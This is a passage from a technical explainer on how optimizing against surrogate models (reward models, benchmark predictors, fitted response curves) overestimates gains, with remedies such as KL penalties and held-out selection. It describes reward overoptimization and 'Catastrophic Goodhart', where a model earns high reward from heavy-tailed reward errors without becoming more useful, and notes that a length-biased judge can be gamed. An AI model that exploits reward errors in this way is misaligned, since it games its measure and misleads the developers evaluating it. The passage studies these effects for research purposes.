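$$f(t)=\begin{cases}y_{\max}\,t/t_0 & t\le t_0\\[2pt] y_{\max}\,(1-t)/(1-t_0) & t>t_0.\end{cases}$$

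The score rises steadily up to $t_0$ and then drops to zero, much as accuracy may improve with the learning rate until training breaks down. The surrogate is a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited noise-free data spread evenly over the range. Its least-squares slope is $(1+t_0)y_{\max}/2$.

With $t_0=0.99$ and a maximum score of 100, the line explains 96% of the variation, and its typical error is 5.8 points. Its highest prediction is 99.5, at $t=1$, where the true score is 0. More data would not change the line. Using half the data to choose $t$ and the other half to fit a second line that checks the choice would not reveal the error, because both lines would be identical.

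The example is artificial, but Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in a realistic simulation of assigning refugees to cities. They built it so that no assignment could raise employment above the level of random assignment. The standard method, which uses a fitted model to evaluate assignments, still estimated gains of about 60%. Published studies of refugee matching that used such methods had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce spurious gains of this size. It does not show that the published gains were false, and one of the teams has since produced estimates that do not depend on a model.

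This failure does the most harm when nobody tests the final configuration. Ordinary Bayesian optimization would train the configuration at $t=1$ and immediately reveal the zero.

### Reward models

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a surrogate for human judgement that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Training searches for replies that the reward model rates highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when this search goes too far. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings, optimized replies against the small models, and scored the results with the large one. As optimization continued, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose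 at first and then fell.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, they fitted the true gain with

$$\text{gain}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

The quantity under the root is the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gain is 0.83 with 10 replies, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.81 with 10,000. Larger reward models and more training ratings raised the peak. The result is several years old, and the "true" score came from another model, so the exact curves may not hold for human ratings.

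*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) connects this decline to heavy-tailed errors in the reward. It studies training that penalizes KL divergence from the original model. If large errors are rare enough and independent of true quality, a weaker penalty leads to better replies. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the original and being no more useful.

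For example, suppose one reply in a million gets a mistaken reward of 1,000. Raising the chance of such a reply to 1% adds 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Choosing the better of two ordinary replies gives a KL divergence of 0.19. The reward models that Kwa and his co-authors measured appeared to have light tails, so this failure is possible but may not be typical.

### Predicting a benchmark score from a few questions

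Running a large benchmark on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so developers sometimes ask only a few of its questions and predict the full score. They fit the predictor to results from source models, which have already answered every question. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at most 50 questions for each new model. When the new models resembled the source models, a regression on 50 random questions cut the average error by 37% compared with averaging the scores on those questions. When the new models were stronger than the source models, most methods did no better than the simple average.

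*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) introduces a more accurate predictor, mRMR++, and tests it the same way. mRMR++ picks questions that are informative about the total score but do not duplicate each other, then fits a regression that also uses pairs of questions. The tests used 30 source models and a tenth of the questions on each of seven benchmarks. In the harder setting, the source models came from the weaker half and the new models from the strongest 30%.

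| Method | Error, similar models | Error, strongest models | Pairs in the right order, similar | Pairs in the right order, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR++ | 1.9 points | 11.4 points | 92% | 76% |
| Average of random questions | 3.5 points | 3.8 points | 88% | 88% |
| AIPW | 3.0 points | 3.6 points | 88% | 88% |

The errors are root-mean-square errors, and the shares of pairs are converted from the published rank correlations. The method that did best on familiar models had three times the error of a plain average on the strongest models. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain this, because the error of mRMR++ stayed at 1.9 points when Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole family of models, such as Qwen, and then predicted its scores.

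A likely explanation is that the regression learned which questions separate weak models from mediocre ones, and strong models get most of those right. The errors also look like a shared bias rather than scatter, because the average absolute error on the strongest models was 10.5 points, nearly as large as the root-mean-square error.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) avoids this with the kind of correction used in prediction-powered inference. It takes the new model's average on randomly chosen questions and raises or lowers it if a regression predicts that the unasked questions are easier or harder. Suppose the model gets 70% of the asked questions right, and the regression predicts 68% on those and 66% on the rest. If a tenth of the questions were asked, the estimate is $70-0.9\times2=68.2\%$. A bad regression makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it in large samples.

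The failure affects the candidates a developer most wants to find, those better than anything seen so far. König and colleagues warn that optimizing against predictions that fail this way risks missing the best model.

### Retraining the surrogate on its own picks

The most direct remedy is to test each recommendation and refit the surrogate, as Bayesian optimization does. If the surrogate in Bastani and colleagues' example were a Gaussian process, one failed run at $t=1$ would lower its predictions nearby, and the search would move back towards the peak.

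Retraining cannot fix a surrogate that has the wrong shape. In the example, the straight line passes through the origin and every true score is zero or more. The line's slope therefore stays positive no matter how many failures at $t=1$ the developer adds, and the search would recommend $t=1$ every time.

Even a flexible surrogate learns only about the regions the search samples. After each correction, the search may exploit another error in a different region, and finding these errors takes a lot of compute if every check is a long training run. If the new results come from the same faulty judge as the old ones, retraining makes the surrogate better at predicting the judge's mistakes.

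### Staying close to tested candidates

A developer can also subtract a penalty for moving away from candidates with known results, as Chen and colleagues did to keep data mixtures close to the natural one. Bastani and colleagues list two variants from earlier work, one that maximizes a cautious lower bound on the result instead of the prediction, and one that limits how far new choices may shift from the old ones.

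Whether a distance penalty works depends on which distance it uses. In the example with the sudden drop, penalizing distance to the nearest tested candidate has no effect because the data cover the whole range. A statistical lower bound also has no effect, because with unlimited data the fitted line has no uncertainty.

Limiting the shift of the whole distribution works much better. Suppose the developer draws $t$ at random instead of fixing it, and chooses the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

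$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat f(t)]-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}),$$

where $\hat f$ is the fitted line. With $\lambda$ at a tenth of the maximum score, most draws fall between 0.8 and 1, and the average true score is about 86 instead of 0. The penalty forces the choices to spread out, and the region where the line is badly wrong is too narrow to do much damage.

If the errors covered a wider region, the same penalty would help less, and if they are heavy-tailed, the search can exploit them while the KL divergence stays very small. The penalty also steers the search away from candidates that are both unusual and good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original model, and acted much like stopping earlier. To choose $\lambda$ under either remedy, the developer needs real results on the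 candidates the search would produce.

### Selecting with held-out labels

Labels not used in the search can provide some of that information. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough. Scoring candidate rules on held-out data instead of the data used to build them cut the overestimate for the winning rule from 0.34 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also halved the loss from not choosing the best rule, though according to the paper, selection bias explains only part of the difference.

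*Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) likewise confirms the winner on fresh data, so it doesn't need a stricter standard of proof to account for every candidate screened.

Ordinary held-out data has a weakness, which is that it may look nothing like what the search produces. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, address this for searches that propose new proteins and other molecules. The developer lists several versions of the search, for instance with 20 different distance penalties, and states what counts as success, such as at least 10% of the proposed molecules exceeding a certain activity. The method then takes four steps:

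1. Run each version of the search and average the surrogate's predictions for its proposals.
2. Compare predictions with real labels on the held-out molecules, giving more weight to molecules that this version of the search would be likely to propose.
3. Use the weighted errors to correct the average, and calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that this version fails the success criterion.
4. Keep every version whose p-value is at most $\alpha/M$, where $M$ is the number of versions on the list and $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate.

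If success means a high average label, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat f(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)\,\big(y_j-\hat f(x_j)\big),$$

where the $x_i$ are the proposals, the $x_j$ are held-out molecules with labels $y_j$, and $w(x)$ is the density ratio, meaning how much more likely the search is to produce $x$ than the process that supplied the labelled data. Suppose the predictions for one version average 0.90, but among held-out molecules of the kind it proposes they are 0.30 too high. The corrected estimate is 0.60. With 20 versions and $\alpha=10\%$, the method keeps a version only if its p-value is 0.005 or less. With a probability of at least 90%, every version it keeps then meets the criterion. It may also keep none.

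The guarantee requires exact density ratios and labelled data that the surrogate has never used. A developer can calculate the ratios if both the search and the source of the labelled data are models that give each candidate a known probability. The ratios are unknown for a search that repeatedly rewrites its best candidates, as GEPA does with instructions. With estimated ratios, the method has no guarantee, but Fannjiang and Park found that it still frequently chose successful versions in simulated protein and RNA tasks.

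The correction also becomes noisy as the search moves away from the labelled data. If a version proposes only one kind of candidate, and that kind makes up 1% of the labelled distribution, only about 10 of 1,000 labels get nonzero weight, and the method will probably reject the version even if it is good. If the search proposes candidates of a kind that the labelled data could never contain, the ratio is undefined and the method cannot be used.

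The guarantee covers a search's proposals as a group, so the candidate with the highest prediction may still be bad. It also assumes that a candidate's label does not depend on how the search found it. A protein's activity meets this condition because physics determines it. A judge's rating of an instruction meets it too, but the guarantee then applies only to the rating. If the judge rewards long answers, instructions that produce them can satisfy the guarantee even when the answers are not helpful.
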